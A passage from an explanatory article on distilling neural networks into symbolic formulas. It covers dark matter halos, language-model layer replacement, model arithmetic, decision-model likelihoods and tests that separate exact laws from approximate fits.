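The extracted formulas can have the same problem. One charge formula from the pruned network has r²(r + 0.036) in the denominator, where r is the distance plus 0.01, an offset the simulation adds to stop the force from becoming infinite. Differentiating the simulated potential gives r²(r − 0.01) instead. If the two forces are scaled to match at long range, the extracted force is about a third too weak at r = 0.1. Tan and colleagues count the form as correct and mention the small added constant.

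### Refitting the constants

When researchers distil several parts of a network into formulas, each formula adds its own error. In the dark matter study, Cranmer and colleagues connected 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, by about 30 million directed edges, so each halo receives about 141 messages on average. (The paper gives the average as 71 neighbours, half of what its edge count implies.) If the message formula overestimates every message by the same small amount, the sum is too high by about 141 times that amount, whereas independent errors of the same size would typically add up to only about 12 times that amount. The node function's formula then receives sums that differ from the ones it was fitted to.

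This is why their procedure ends by refitting all the constants to the original data. Refitting keeps the network's numerical errors from affecting the constants, but it doesn't restore a missing term. Lemos and colleagues similarly retrained the planets' masses after replacing their edge function with Newton's law.

For the Lorenz system, Tan and colleagues instead kept the extracted formulas fixed and retrained the linear layers around them for 200 epochs. This reduced the unexplained variance on the test half of the trajectory only slightly, from 0.18% to 0.15%. Retraining improved the coordinates but could not remove the wrong cubic terms. If the surrounding layers were more flexible, retraining them could even hide a bad formula, because they could compensate for its errors.

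### A useful formula for dark matter

Nobody knows of an exact law for the quantity in the dark matter study. Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict a halo's overdensity δ, which measures how far the density around it exceeds the average, from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. They extracted

δᵢ ≈ C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ),  with  eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the seven C's are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

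The fitted constants are a reason to doubt that this formula is a law of nature. With the exponent C₇ at 20.3, a neighbour's weight falls from 89% of its maximum at 10% below a certain distance to 13% at 10% above it. The formula therefore mostly adds up the mass within a fixed radius, as the hand-designed formula does. The cutoff may just reflect how the researchers smoothed the density before calculating δ.

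The formula still predicted unfamiliar cases better than the network did. The researchers left out the densest 20% of halos, those with δ above 1, and repeated the procedure on the rest. The extracted formula had the same form as before. The table shows the average errors.

| | Halos used in training | Densest 20%, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

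The network fitted the training data better than the formula did, either because the formula misses something real or because the network had partly memorized the data. On the held-out halos, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by 10%. The network's error probably rose more because a ReLU network extends its outermost linear pieces beyond the training data, and relatively few examples determine those pieces. The formula has only seven constants, which were fitted to all the training data.

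The test used one split of one simulation, and the paper gives no result for the hand-designed formula on the held-out halos. Any sensible formula with a few constants might have done as well. But the test shows that an approximate formula can generalize better than the network it came from.

### Replacing layers of a language model

Language models have no part whose job is as clear as that of a graph network's edge function. Tan and colleagues tried to replace the 28 feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. These layers process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Each layer takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536.

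A formula search can't handle that many inputs, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to compress each layer's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to eight. PySR then searched for eight formulas per layer. The researchers replaced the layers with the formulas one at a time, starting with the layers whose replacement did the least harm.

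They measured the damage by perplexity, where a value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The original model scored 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose with the formulas and with two controls. The first compresses the inputs and outputs but still runs the original layer, and the second skips the layer.

| Layers replaced | Gain in speed with formulas | Added perplexity, formulas | Added perplexity, compression only | Added perplexity, layers skipped |
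|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 9.8% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 18.7% | 6.4 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 28.8% | 19.7 | 58.7 | 40.8 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that compression causes most of the loss. In their tests of individual layers, compression alone did about as much damage as compression and formulas together, except in the second layer. There, compression alone added 4.8 to the perplexity, but the formulas added 1,982.

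With seven layers replaced, the formulas even did better than the original layers on compressed inputs, possibly because the formulas were fitted to give good average outputs for such inputs, while the original layers were never trained on them. The control therefore doesn't cleanly separate the two sources of error.

When Tan and colleagues replaced up to seven layers with formulas, they avoided only between a fifth and a third of the damage from removing those layers altogether, even though they had picked the layers that mattered least. The damage also grew faster than the number of layers. For the ten layers that were least damaging to replace, the perplexity increases from replacing each one alone added up to about 4.9, but replacing all ten together increased perplexity by 19.7. Tan and colleagues attribute this to having fitted each layer's formulas in isolation. The layers may also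 overlap in function, so that the model can make up for one missing layer but not for several.

In Tan and colleagues' measurements, the small model Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity as the version with five replaced layers, 14.21, and is 14% faster. It is also faster and has lower perplexity than the versions with six or seven replaced layers. Tan and colleagues nevertheless say that all the versions with one to seven replaced layers offer a competitive trade-off between speed and perplexity.

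### Distilled arithmetic

The same researchers also distilled Llama-3.2-1B as a whole. They asked it to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit and count the ones in a string of six binary digits, and then ran PySR on the answers. For multiplication, the selected formula was

x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

Tan and colleagues interpret the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. The term is usually small, but it becomes very large when 31.3 sin x₀ is close to 1.66. For x₀ = 132, it changes the product by more than 80%, no matter how the published constants were rounded. The sine of a whole number in radians varies almost at random from one number to the next, so the search may have used it to fit a few scattered wrong answers.

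PySR's lists included the correct formulas for addition, multiplication and temperature, but the selection rule ranked longer ones higher. For counting, the correct formula was not on the list, and the selected one doesn't use the last two digits. These formulas describe the model's answers but don't show how its layers produce them.

Training a transformer with most of its weights fixed at zero can make its layers easier to study. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the smallest part of such a model that could still do a given simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with a similar training loss. Sparser weights make the model easier to interpret but less capable, although enlarging the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. The researchers looked for these small parts, called circuits, and not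 for formulas, but a small circuit would be a much better target for symbolic regression than a whole layer.

### Fitting closely without serving the purpose

Symbolic regression usually minimizes the error between the formula and the network. *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (Fernandez and Li, 2026) shows that this can be the wrong goal for a model of human decisions. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries. The four parameters are the speed of accumulation, the distance to the boundaries, the starting point, and the time spent on everything other than deciding.

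Psychologists estimate the parameters from people's choices and response times by finding the values that make the data most likely. Fernandez and Li trained a network to calculate the logarithm of this likelihood, then used PySR to distill the network into a formula.

A small error in a log-likelihood can shift a parameter estimate more than a large one. Suppose the true log-likelihood of a measurement y is −(y − θ)²/2, where θ is the unknown parameter. Adding 1 to it gives a mean squared error of 1 but leaves the best estimate of θ unchanged. Adding 0.1θ instead shifts the estimate by 0.1, although the mean squared error is only about 0.003 when θ is spread evenly between −1 and 1.

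Fernandez and Li therefore added a term to the search objective that rewards a formula for recovering known parameters. For each simulated person, the program tries a range of values for one parameter, keeps the other three at their true values, and picks the value with the highest likelihood. The reward is larger when these estimates correlate with the true values and smaller when they fall at the ends of the range. If this term has a weight of 0, the search minimizes only the squared error.

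| Weight on recovery | Formulas found | Formulas that recovered all four parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 968 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 560 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 486 | 19.5% |
| 3 | 634 | 15.6% |
| 10 | 723 | 2.1% |

A weight of 10 probably made the likelihood itself count for too little in the search. The formula that Fernandez and Li highlight had a squared error of 1.05, twice the median for all the formulas, but it recovered every parameter with a correlation of at least 0.88. For 85% of the simulated people, a formula from the ordinary search gave an estimate of the starting point that was stuck at one end of the allowed range, even though its correlations were 0.78 or more.

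None of these formulas is the exact likelihood, which is an infinite series. The highlighted one resembles the series' leading term, which recovered the parameters about as well. An approximation was good enough for this purpose and at least 27 times faster to evaluate than the exact series.

Biologists often want to learn which parts of a system affect one another. *Co2ODE* (de Pomereu and Fröhlich, 2026) modelled how signals pass through cells in which researchers had increased the activity of a single gene. The aim was to predict the level of one protein marker and find which other markers influenced it. A version with a neural network had an error of 16.0%, compared with 23.4% for a version with short equations.

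The equations were trained directly on the data, so distillation did not cause this gap. The error was still 21.2% with all 85 available terms, and cutting them to three or four added only 2.2 percentage points, so keeping the equations short was not the main cause either. Part of the rest may come from the symbolic version having one hidden variable to summarize the other markers, while the neural version had four.

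The learned structure was a bigger problem than the error. When de Pomereu and Fröhlich trained the neural version from different random starting points, it often selected the same markers, but the connections it found between them agreed no more than expected by chance. Adding a reward for choosing markers on known biological pathways changed the selection considerably but left the error almost the same, so the data could not determine which structure was right. In the symbolic version, some equations were short only because one method of removing terms had reduced the target marker's equation to a constant, which happened in 11 of 38 conditions.

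### Formulas that hold near one input

Even if no formula fits a network everywhere, one may fit it near a particular input. LIME, a common method for explaining predictions, fits a linear model to the network's outputs around one example. SLIME uses symbolic regression instead and also includes nearby examples from the real data. Tan and colleagues compared the two on eight datasets, with five examples from each.

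SLIME usually matched the network better than LIME did, but some of its formulas fit poorly. On the two datasets with numerical targets, house prices and concrete strength, its R² was negative in four of ten cases, compared with nine for LIME. A negative R² means that predicting the local average would have been more accurate. The formulas also differ from one example to the next, as expected of local approximations. A term that recurs may still be informative. Three of the five house-price formulas contain x₀/x₅, which in the standard version of that dataset is median income divided by average household size.

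### Telling exact formulas from good fits

A low error is weak evidence that a formula is exact. *Vitrify Exact Learning* describes a program that grades its results as verified, conjectured or merely fitted. On 132 targets with slight noise, it verified no formulas. All ten conjectured formulas passed an accuracy test, but 60 of the 77 fitted ones failed.

Extrapolation is a stronger test because an exact law stays accurate outside the range of the training data. If the same law applies there, a sharp rise in error is strong evidence that the formula is only approximate. Passing the test is less conclusive, because the dark matter formula is approximate and still extrapolated well to the densest halos.

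Researchers can also retrain the network from different initial weights. The formula should keep the same form, and constants like a spring's rest length shouldn't change. The orbit transformers failed a related test because each sample gave a different law. But all the runs can share a mistake, such as fitting a false pair law to three-body forces, so researchers should also vary the range of the data.

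The constants in an extracted formula can show that it is only approximate. An exponent of 20.3 suggests a smoothed cutoff, and a small number added to r suggests that the network couldn't fit a steep curve. Sometimes the same constant can be estimated in two ways. For the heat equation, Tan and colleagues got a diffusivity of 0.201 from the extracted formula and 0.196 directly from the network. A much larger disagreement would mean that at least one estimate was wrong.

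Researchers can also test a formula by putting it back into the network and measuring the error on new data. If the formula is exact and the other parts work properly, the predictions should be at least as good as before. They improved for the solar system, while for Qwen they got worse with every layer. But an improvement doesn't prove the formula is exact, since the inexact Lorenz formulas were also more accurate than their network on new trajectories.
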